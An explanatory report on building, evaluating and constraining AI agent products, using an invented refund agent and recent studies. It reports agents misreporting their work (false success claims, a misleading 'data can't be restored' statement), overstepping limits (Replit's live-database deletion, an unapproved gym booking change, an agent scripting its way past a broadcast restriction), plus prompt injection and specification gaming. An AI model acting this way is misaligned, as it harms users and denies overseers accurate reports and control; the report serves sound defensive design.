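# Designing, testing and monitoring a single AI agent product

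## What an agent product is and the stages of its life

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats until it finishes the job or needs a person to step in. An agent product is an agent that a business has set up for a particular job. Examples include coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and agents that turn submitted documents into structured records, carry out research for staff or answer customers' queries. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They found that companies in mid-2026 commonly used fairly flexible agents internally, where staff or automated checks could review the output, but kept customer-facing agents narrow, with strict limits on what each one could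 do.

### The loop, the model and the harness

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each photograph, pick out the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense, submit it) and starts work. Then the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent's plan does not cover this, and the agent has no record of the cap. It might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then revise the plan based on the policy. The system's response becomes part of the model's input, and the model chooses the next step from there, without a programmer having written that step in advance.

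The model does the planning, but by itself it only produces output such as text, so it cannot file a receipt. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It runs the loop, turns the model's output into tool calls, feeds the results back, and supplies context, memory, tools and permissions. It can also impose approval checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person allows the next action. The environment consists of the files, databases and services outside the harness that the agent can reach.

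The product adds business decisions about which job the agent does, for whom, in which systems, under whose policy, and who answers for its mistakes. Two products that share a model can therefore carry very different risks. Anthropic notes that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### A refund agent for an online shop

As an example, an invented online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent carries out 1,000 runs a day, and each run is one job for one real customer. It has three tools, which verify a customer's identity, issue a refund and send a confirmation. It may refund up to $100 on its own, but must stop at an approval checkpoint before refunding more.

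This agent is based on an illustrative refund task in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing. In that task, an agent has ten turns to verify a frustrated customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The shop and its volume of 1,000 runs a day are added here. If every run ended in one refund at the limit, the shop would pay out $100,000 a day without anyone approving a payment. A fault in one run out of a hundred would affect ten customers a day.

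In an uneventful run, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The harness gives the model this message with the order record and the shop's refund policy. The model calls the identity tool, which returns a match. It then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, reads the response, calls the confirmation tool and writes a closing message. If the identity check fails, the model might instead ask for another detail or pass the case to a staff member.

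A chatbot given the same complaint would explain the refund policy and perhaps link to a form. A wrong explanation can do harm, but the chatbot doesn't pay out any money. A fixed automated workflow does, following steps that a programmer has set. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes an agent as a system in which the model directs the process and chooses the tools. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the sequence of steps, even if language models perform some of them. For example, the shop could build a refund workflow in which a model extracts the order number and the reason from the customer's message, and ordinary code then checks the date and the amount, pays the refund and sends a standard email.

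For the cracked kettle, that workflow would probably be the better choice because it would be cheaper, faster and easier to test. Anthropic advises builders to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only where it demonstrably improves results. An agent is worth its extra cost when requests are hard to route in advance, such as when a customer has returned two items out of three, paid partly with a gift card and quoted the wrong order number. Customer support gets many requests like this, and Anthropic calls it a natural use for agents, partly because software can carry out the actions and the business can measure whether the agent resolved the case.

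Many products fall between the two designs. Reid and colleagues describe customer-facing systems in which one component routes a query to a specialist component in a single hand-off, and neither has much freedom. The builders give up flexibility to keep control. The refund agent's scope is similarly tight because the model picks the next step but has only three tools.

### A refund that never happened

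Before the shop lets the agent serve real customers, its engineers test it. They write a task, which is one test case with a defined starting state and criteria for success. For the cracked kettle, the starting state is a copy of the shop's database that contains a paid order and no refund, plus a simulated customer with a complaint. The criterion is that exactly one $60 refund for that order exists at the end.

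The agent's attempt at the task is a trial. Suppose the refund tool returns an error, but the agent still ends the conversation by telling the customer that $60 is on its way. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including the messages, the tool calls and the error. The outcome is the state of the environment when the agent stops, which here is a database with no refund. A grader is the code, model or person that scores the transcript or the outcome. Code that checks the database for the refund will mark this trial as a failure, but a grader that reads only the closing message will probably pass it.

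*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this kind of failure false success. The paper examined 9,876 recorded trials from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and compared what agents claimed at the end with what had happened in the database. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline trials and 48% of failed retail trials, or about one in ten of all trials in each domain. These rates are approximate because the closing messages were sorted by matching phrases, which agreed with human checks in 91.5% of 200 cases. The trials used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better or worse.

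An agent's own account of its work can still help an engineer find where a trial went wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how agents report their progress, treats such accounts as useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when trusted system records can show the same thing. To check whether the refund agent issued a refund, an engineer would rely on the payment record.

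### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional software test gives a piece of code a fixed input and compares the output with an expected value. Engineers can test much of an agent product this way, including the refund tool, the identity check and the code that blocks payments above $100. The behaviour that emerges when a model chooses what to do with them is harder to test.

The same input can produce different runs of an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each one ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. Although nothing changed between attempts, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, because details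 of how the hardware processes requests slightly alter the calculation. Trials of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different solution strategies.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks to see which parts of their behaviour vary. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The wording of the final message matched exactly less than 5% of the time. A test that requires the final message to match a stored answer exactly would therefore fail nearly every good trial.

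Yagubyan also found that variation in the choice of tools predicted failure, while variation in the arguments did not. The second finding may not apply to refund amounts, which have one right value, because many of the arguments that varied in his study were search phrases or message wordings, where several versions work equally well. He also tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the practical lesson does not depend on the exact figures. A single pass is weak evidence, so engineers need repeated trials and measures such as pass^k, the probability that all of k trials succeed.

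An error early in a run can also affect the steps that follow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, so a test that checked those steps one at a time would have found little wrong.

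The same researchers traced the origin of the error in 95 failed trials. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the trial. In 72% of the trials, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are only a rough guide to a product like the refund agent, because the systems studied all had several agents and a language model annotated the trials. The sample also leaves out successful trials, in which agents may have made early mistakes and corrected them.

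*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on one mechanism. An agent's history is the input for its next decision, so a failed action stays in view even if it changed nothing in the environment. The researchers resumed unfinished trials in a text simulation of household chores, each from the same state and with the same number of actions left. Adding one failed action and its error message to the history lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while adding neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The extra harm is modest and was measured in only one simulated environment, but it shows that a record of failure can itself make an agent's next steps worse.

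Agents also act on real systems, where a payment is harder to reverse than a change to a test database that engineers can reset after each trial. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that when current frameworks roll an agent back to an earlier point, the restored agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system can detect a repeat. But a model writes its request anew each time, and the second version may differ enough that the key no longer matches. If the shop's refund tool pays the customer but loses the response, an agent that tries again could pay twice. The researchers estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed trials.

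### Seven stages in a loop

Building an agent product therefore involves more than writing and checking code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven recurring stages from interviews with people who build software-engineering agents. The table shows what each stage produces and what that would mean for the refund agent.

| Stage | What it produces | For the refund agent |
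|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A statement of intended behaviour, boundaries and constraints | The refund policy, the $100 limit and the cases that go to staff |
| Evaluation | Criteria for judging behaviour and comparing versions | Tasks such as the cracked kettle, with their graders |
| Data | Test material and, where a team trains a model, training examples | Past refund requests with the correct decisions |
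| Construction | A working combination of model and harness | A chosen model, its instructions, three tools and their permissions |
| Testing and deployment | Evidence that a version is ready, followed by a release | Results from repeated trials, then a live version |
| Human feedback | Findings from live use | Complaints, and staff reviews of transcripts |
| Adaptive maintenance | Updates that keep pace with changes in the underlying models | A revised harness and fresh trials when the model changes |

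Evaluation comes before construction because a team without criteria cannot tell whether its latest change helped. Writing the tasks early also exposes disagreements about the job. Two engineers can read the same refund policy and disagree about a customer who reports damage a day after the deadline, and they have to settle the disagreement to write down the task's right answer. The data stage is conditional, because a team that adapts an existing model through written instructions alone often needs no training data. Construction usually starts with such instructions, since the teams Lyu and colleagues interviewed tended to try prompting an existing model before training it further.

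The scheme comes from software engineering, where automated tests can check much of an agent's work. For refunds, the payment record can be used in a similar way to answer some questions, but not whether the agent treated an angry customer well. The order of the stages still carries over easily to the shop, because it doesn't depend on the product being code.

The stages form a loop because the team keeps finding reasons in later stages to redo earlier ones. Suppose a customer complains that a promised refund never arrived. A member of staff reads the transcript and finds that the agent announced success after the refund tool returned an error. The engineers go back to evaluation and turn the case into a new task. They then return to construction and change the harness so that it blocks the confirmation until a payment record exists. They run new trials and then release the new version. If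 the team also finds that nobody had decided what the agent should tell a customer while the payment system is down, it has to reopen the requirements.

A change of model can restart the loop even when no customer has complained. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself, and that these become outdated as models improve. The shop might have made its agent reread the refund policy before every tool call because an earlier model tended to lose track of it. With a newer model, that step may only add cost and delay, and the engineers can find out by running the same tasks with and without it. The limit on unapproved refunds, however, caps what a mistake can cost, so a more capable model is not in itself a reason to remove it.

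## How teams build and test agents now

Companies rarely publish how their agents work, so researchers have had to ask the people who build them. The most detailed study so far is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), who gathered their data from April to November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six running a final pilot. Their online survey of people who build agents drew 306 responses, and the main analysis uses the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every survey question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

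| Practice | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes at most four steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People write the agent's instructions, with or without a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| Team uses an existing model without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
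| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A model judge checks it | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Coded rules check it | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Team has no benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

These runs are short. The refund agent handles the cracked kettle with three tool calls and a closing message, so it would fall in the group with at most four steps. The workflows were also more rigid than the word "agent" implies. In one insurance product, the system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but cannot change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent migrated code inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, where software checked its changes before anyone merged them.

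Most teams adapted their agents by prompting, which means rewriting the instructions, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Teams told the interviewers that tuning weights takes a lot of work and that they would have to redo it whenever the provider replaced the model. Six of the 20 teams used tuned models. Five had trained a model further on examples, usually for a specialised business or a large client, and the sixth used reinforcement learning for scientific research.

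The figures on evaluation need the most care. The 74% represents 23 of 31 respondents. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The question also counted both teams whose experts judged test results during development and teams whose staff approved an agent's proposed actions in live use, so a company could count towards the 74% without ever having tested its agent systematically. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human checks. In the interviews, every team that used a model judge also used human checks. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, sent the doubtful ones to an expert and spot-checked a sample of the rest.

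Pan and colleagues use "benchmark" to mean a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, which is close to what this report calls an evaluation suite. Of the five teams that had built one, one wrote it from scratch with expert labels and four assembled theirs from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets. The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Some of these teams worked in regulated fields with little public data, and collecting and labelling their own could take months. Some had clients who each had their own tools and rules, so one benchmark could not work for all of them. The refund shop is better placed to build one because it has a file of past requests and knows how staff decided them.

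Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts and recruited outwards from there. They advertised the survey at agent-building events, through a Berkeley online course and on social media. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". The main analysis also contains only systems that reached users. Without a matching group of failed projects, the study can show that deployed agents tend to be simple, but not that simplicity led to their deployment.

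### Evaluation at the start of development

Lyu and colleagues, whose seven stages appear in the previous section, interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents from 12 organisations between February and May 2026. They then surveyed 80 other builders of such agents.

Many of the interviewees now set evaluation criteria early and used the results to decide what to change next, instead of treating evaluation as a final check. "Without evaluation, you are completely blind," one said. One interviewee's company built benchmarks for almost every feature, and another's data-science team ran evaluations after each deployment. Not every team had adopted the full approach.

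Teams had also begun to review and test the agent's written specifications as they would other engineering products, and to keep them under version control, which records every change. These specifications include the agent's prompts, its skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work), the rules for what goes into its context and the behaviour of its harness. Reviewing and tracking them matters because rewording a sentence can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changing the code can. If someone at the shop edits the instruction about customers who report damage a day late, version control lets the engineers see which trials ran under which wording, and restore the old one if results get worse.

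Yet 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was any good. Some tests encoded old or incomplete requirements, so they rejected solutions that were valid or even better. Scores could also change when the system had not, and one interviewee could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the harness. Another said public benchmarks became useless within about a quarter because developers optimised for them. Building realistic test environments and rerunning the tests after every change were both expensive.

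Testing agents is probably harder in work such as legal research, which has fewer automatic checks than software, but not necessarily in every field outside software. The interviewees had trouble partly because qualities like maintainability and good taste in code are hard to score. A refund agent's main task doesn't have this problem, although its tone with customers is hard to judge.

Between 71% and 95% of respondents to the follow-up survey agreed with each of the process changes the researchers had identified. This is weaker support than it appears, because respondents were rating prewritten statements, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and the other 25 through personal networks and LinkedIn. The two groups gave similar ratings. The interviewees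 were less varied, as 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies.

### Deployment in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute look beyond software firms in their August 2026 report for the Australian government. They thank ten people for consultations on industry practice but give no counts, so their account is best read as informed observation. They describe flexible internal agents and narrow customer-facing ones, a split that follows from what each business stands to lose. A customer-facing agent puts the company's reputation at risk, and in sectors such as finance it may also have to satisfy a regulator. Companies therefore give these agents high-volume work with little discretion. A typical one answers queries by following a handbook of standard procedures, bases each answer on retrieved documents and refuses if it finds no relevant source.

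Reid and colleagues report that most of the agent start-ups they knew of were selling tightly scoped agents. They had expected that start-ups might be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents, because start-ups can tolerate more risk. Systems in which a company deliberately connects several agents were also rare, apart from coding tools that hand parts of a job to temporary worker agents.

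Three months later, companies were still limiting what agents could do, though some of the systems had grown. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) covers banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate the simulations used to plan the electrical grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, up to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to prepare a credit memo, and staff are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. Still, the DBS example shows that a company can use an elaborate system and keep a firm human check on it, so the number of agents or steps does not by itself show how much a company trusts its agents.

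### What has changed since 2025

Differences between the teams studied may explain some of the apparent progress in testing between 2025 and spring 2026. In 2025, three-quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark. By spring 2026, Lyu and colleagues were describing development organised around evaluation, but the teams they studied built coding agents, mostly at large technology companies. Pan and colleagues included teams working on insurance claims, human resources and chemistry. Coding agents are easier to test because code can be compiled and run against tests.

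Two surveys from the months in between show how much the results depend on who answers and what they are asked. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in late November 2025, and 52.4% of organisations said they ran evaluations on test sets before deployment. Soon afterwards, *AlphaEval* (2026) reported on 27 AI product companies linked to a single start-up accelerator. Only three (11%) had structured test data with an automated evaluation pipeline, and seven had no explicit criteria.

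Practice cannot have changed that much in a few weeks. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and its survey probably reached many people who already used them. The wording may matter more, since running tests on a set of examples is much less demanding than having an automated pipeline. Nine more of the accelerator's companies relied on small sets of model answers that staff checked by hand. Counting them, 44% had some kind of test set, which is not far from LangChain's figure. Figures for testing on live traffic need the same caution. LangChain found that 37.3% of its respondents did this, while a 2026 survey described in Machine Learning Times found that about a quarter of enterprises had real-time quality checks.

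Both large surveys reached the same two findings with different samples, which is better evidence than any single percentage. Human review was more common than model judges (60% against 53% in LangChain's survey, 74% against 52% in Pan and colleagues'), and most teams did not change the model's weights.

Interpreting test results seems to have remained difficult too. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on language-model products, some of them much simpler than agents (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Many relied partly on "vibe checks", reading a few outputs and forming an impression. Others collected proper data but could not act on it because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. A year later, Lyu and colleagues heard a similar complaint from people with far more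 resources.

Some evidence suggests that agents are taking on longer jobs. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 57% of organisations said they used agents for multi-stage workflows, and 16% ran them across several teams. But Anthropic sells the models these agents use, and a multi-stage workflow can still be a fixed sequence with a person checking each stage. Some of the systems Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 already had more than 20 subtasks. Stronger evidence of a change would require asking comparable teams the same questions in both years. Even repeated surveys can be hard to interpret. For example, Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports VentureBeat's finding that the share of enterprises letting agents make unreviewed production changes, or planning to, fell from 75% to 56% between July and August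 2026.

Recruitment through professional networks probably biases most of these results toward careful testing, because people who attend agent-building events, or whose employers let them discuss their methods, are likely to test more carefully than average. If so, the share of all teams without a benchmark in 2025 may have been higher than 75%, and Lyu and colleagues' account of early evaluation describes the leading companies better than the typical one. The direction of any bias in Reid and colleagues' results is harder to guess because they do not explain how they chose the people they consulted.

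### Why teams restrict their agents

Pan and colleagues argue that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep their agents reliable. On this account, a team that cannot verify an agent's work keeps the runs short and has a person check the result. But the jobs companies have chosen may simply not need anything more elaborate. If verification is the obstacle, teams should be holding back more capable agents, and should loosen the limits where checking is easy. They should have little reason to build such agents if simple designs are enough.

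Pan and colleagues' data give some support to the first explanation but don't settle the matter. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents only read data, so a person had to make any change. In the survey, agents could take more steps before a person intervened when the results included prototypes and research systems, which fits the idea that teams tighten control before release. But research systems may have different jobs. Interviewees also gave speed and the complexity of the problem as reasons for limiting steps, and two teams skipped further training because existing models already met their needs.

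For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. They recorded what each company used in its everyday work separately from what it had only tried out. Four companies had gone further in their experiments than in everyday use. One of these, which worked under safety regulation, had built agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. The company could not rely on the agents for safety-related work because that work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and nobody could supply those for a system whose output varied.

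The other eight companies reported no experiments beyond their current level of use, and five of them used only assistants. The study offers no evidence that these companies had capable agents waiting for approval, or that they were content with simple tools. Some companies could not send confidential data to the strongest cloud models and had to run weaker ones on their own machines. Others had important knowledge scattered across documents that an agent could not reach. Better verification alone would not solve either problem. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through professional networks that favoured people already interested in AI.

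Neople, which makes AI customer-support workers for online shops, loosened the limits on its product as evidence came in. According to Product Talk's *Lessons from 9 AI Product Teams*, the first version only drafted replies. Support staff could copy a draft to edit it or send it directly, and Neople tracked which they chose. Once staff consistently sent drafts unchanged, Neople added automatic replies, and later it let the system cancel orders and process refunds. Trainline, a rail-ticket seller in the same collection, let its agent plan freely from the start but gave it few tools, and the refund tool in its proof of concept was a mock-up. Both accounts come from product podcast interviews with the companies, so less successful attempts are probably missing.

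A third explanation is that the agents were not good enough. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated shop for computer parts. The best model they tested in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived. The paper suggests that the ten-step limits reported by Pan and colleagues reflect real limits in capability, but its experiment did not compare short runs with long ones, and stronger models have since appeared.

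If teams limited agents only because models weren't capable enough, better models should have led to looser limits. There are signs of this in coding, but users' experience also seems to matter. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, as summarised by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Looser limits are easier to allow in coding because developers can run tests and undo bad changes. Reid and colleagues still found tight limits on customer-facing agents in mid-2026.

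On balance, the evidence suggests that verification constrains some teams, while simple designs are enough for many others. Both can be true within one product. More freedom wouldn't help the refund agent handle a cracked kettle, but it might help with a complicated partial return. The shop would first need good evidence that the agent gets such cases right.

The $100 limit exists for a different reason. The shop can verify any refund from the payment record, but only after the money has gone. Better tests could justify raising the limit by showing that mistakes are rare, whereas checking more payments afterwards would mainly show how much the shop had lost.

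## Designing the agent's job, limits, context and tools

The $100 limit is one of several decisions the shop should make before writing a prompt. A workable order is to choose the job, write down what counts as success and what the agent must never do, decide how much freedom the job requires, and grant permissions to match. The context, tools and user controls come next because they depend on those decisions. A team that starts with the tools will probably give the agent whatever access is convenient and find out later which access was dangerous.

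### A job with a checkable result

A good first test of a job is whether someone can tell afterwards if the agent did it properly. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that a model's general test scores cannot show this for a particular business, because the company that trained the model knew nothing about that business's customers, data or rules. The people who depend on the agent therefore have to define a good result and check for it. Benthall and Clark also argue, without experimental evidence, that a simpler and faster model may often be enough once this is done. In the survey of builders by Lyu and colleagues, 75% rated it effective to design the validation before assigning the task.

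"Keep customers happy" would be a poor job for the refund agent, because it could raise its satisfaction score by refunding everyone while the shop lost money. Security specialists call this specification gaming. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from four allied countries, gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

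A better job is to decide refund requests for delivered orders under the written policy and pay those that qualify. The payment record then shows most of the result, but not whether the kettle was cracked, so the shop has to ask for a photograph or accept paying some false claims.

The Five Eyes agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler change would remove the task. If the shop always refunds broken items under $15 without asking questions, a button on the order page can issue the refund without an agent.

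### Writing down success and prohibitions

The definition of success should describe the outcome, because an agent can follow every step and still fail to refund the customer. For an eligible request, success means one refund of the right amount to the original payment method and a confirmation that matches the payment record. For an ineligible request, it means no refund, an accurate explanation and a way to reach a member of staff.

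Prohibitions are harder to write because nobody can list every shortcut an agent might take. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user in Australia. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which few people would think to prohibit, and could not reverse the removal. The user had approved neither action.

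It is therefore safer to list what the agent may do and send everything else to a person. Prohibitions are still useful when a forbidden action looks like a good way to reach the goal. The refund agent might split a $180 refund into two payments of $90, or promise the money before the payment has gone through. The specification should explicitly prohibit both.

Much of the skill in writing a specification is finding words that two competent people would read differently. Replacing "reported promptly" with "reported within 14 days of delivery" removes most of the doubt. The writer can then test the rule with one case before the deadline, one after it and one exactly on it. Recording the reason for a rule also helps, because the agent will meet cases the writer didn't foresee. If a shop wrote the 14-day rule to stop people from returning worn goods, a claim about a kettle that arrived in pieces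 on a delayed delivery should probably go to staff instead of being refused automatically.

### Fixed workflow or open loop

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide its own steps). A team can adjust one without the other. For example, it can give the refund agent a lot of freedom in how it questions a customer while tightly limiting what it can do to the shop's systems.

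In a fixed workflow, engineers know the order of steps and can test each path. Errors can build up more in an open loop. Benthall and Clark point out that an agent with 90% accuracy on each step completes a four-step job correctly only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 99% per step, the refund agent would get about 96% of four-step runs right and about 39 of its 1,000 daily runs wrong.

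But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected, and correcting errors is one of the main reasons to use a loop. If the identity check fails because the customer mistyped a postcode, an agent can notice and ask again, while a workflow can do that only if a programmer planned for it. The number of cases to plan for also grows quickly. Three complications that may or may not be present, such as a gift card, a partial return and a wrong order number, can combine in eight ways, and ten can combine in 1,024 ways.

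A workflow is therefore better when the steps are known, the inputs are regular or an auditor needs proof that every step took place. A loop is better when each step depends on what was learned in the last one, provided the team can check the result and mistakes do little harm. This advice is based on reasoning and practitioners' experience, so a team that wants firmer evidence should run both designs on its own tasks.

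Most business systems combine the two, according to IMDA. In one of its case studies, Bank of Singapore's agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. The agents extract, draft and check within a set workflow that they can't start themselves, and a person validates the memo. The refund agent can use a similar mix. Code ensures that the identity check comes before any refund and payment comes before confirmation. Between those steps, the agent chooses what to ask and when to give up and call for help.

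### How many approval checkpoints

IMDA also describes how Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were low-severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, and the case study gives no error rates, but the scoring method is easy to copy.

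Designers can use the same three questions to decide how many checkpoints other agents need. If an action is reversible and a mistake would do little harm, it needs no approval as long as someone samples the results later. If an action is irreversible and a mistake would do serious harm, it needs approval, provided that the reviewer can judge it from what is on the screen. If such an action is also hard to check, an approval button gives little protection, and it is better not to give the agent that action. A person doesn't need to check actions that code can check reliably.

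For payments, a rough calculation helps to set the threshold. A checkpoint pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*

where *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from each one and *r* is the cost of a review. Suppose that 2% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches three-quarters of them, and three minutes of the reviewer's time costs $1.50. The break-even loss is then $1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.75), or $100. If only 1% of refunds are wrong, it rises to $200. Approving all 1,000 runs would take 50 hours of staff time a day.

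These inputs are invented, and a real shop would have to measure them. The catch rate is the least certain, because people who see too many requests tend to approve them without much thought. Dishonest customers may also learn the limit and claim $99, which would raise the error rate for claims just below it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval, and must not leave this to the agent. In the shop's case, code compares the refund amount with $100 to determine whether it needs approval. The agent may ask for help with a smaller refund if the case is unclear, but it cannot skip approval for a larger one, even if the case seems obvious.

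### Why a prohibition in a prompt is not enforcement

A prompt affects what a model is likely to do, but not what its tools allow. Suppose the shop's instructions to the agent include "never refund more than $100 without approval", but the refund tool accepts any amount. The model may give this rule too little weight among everything else in its context, and in a long run the rule may drop out of the context. A customer may also try prompt injection, planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction, such as a false note that a manager has approved $900. A check inside the refund tool avoids these problems because the code compares the amount with the limit regardless of what is in the model's context.

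The best-known example is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it not to make any more changes without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

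Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had working access to the live database. A clearer or more emphatic instruction would not have removed that access, but separating the development and live databases does, at least during development.

Lyu and colleagues heard of two similar incidents. In one, an agent started several thousand helper agents, which filled their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In the other, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages. The second case suggests that moving a rule from the prompt into code isn't enough if the code has a flaw and the agent can look for it. An agent that could not run scripts would have been far less likely to find the flaw.

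In a survey of people who build coding agents, 80.8% rated enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt as effective, the third-highest rating among 12 practices. Such enforcement includes intercepting tool calls, minimising access, sandboxing and requiring human authorisation. These ratings are opinions, and nobody measured how many incidents the practice prevented. The argument for it doesn't depend much on the survey, though, because a payment tool set to reject a $900 payment will reject it however the model behaves.

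### Four ways to enforce a limit

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The Five Eyes agencies describe an imagined company that ignores this principle. Its agent sorts support tickets, and the company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing the component's privileges, then grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the system keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier, the attacker can reach account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Either narrower access or a new permission check at each request would have contained the damage. The refund agent, for example, needs only one customer's order, so the harness can fetch that record and the agent never needs to search the database.

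The shop can put further limits inside the refund tool. The tool should limit the total refunded on each order, because the agent could get around a limit on each payment by splitting the refund. It should have no field for a bank account and always refund the original payment method, so that even a customer who fools the agent can't redirect the money. The tool can also prevent a double payment if a response is lost and the agent tries again. If code builds the request's unique key from the order number and the items, the second attempt will match the first even if the model words it differently.

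A sandbox limits what the agent can damage when its actions are hard to predict. It matters most for agents that write and run code, which can do almost anything their environment allows. The refund agent runs no code in live use, so the shop needs a sandbox mainly for trials, with a copy of the database and a payment service that moves no money.

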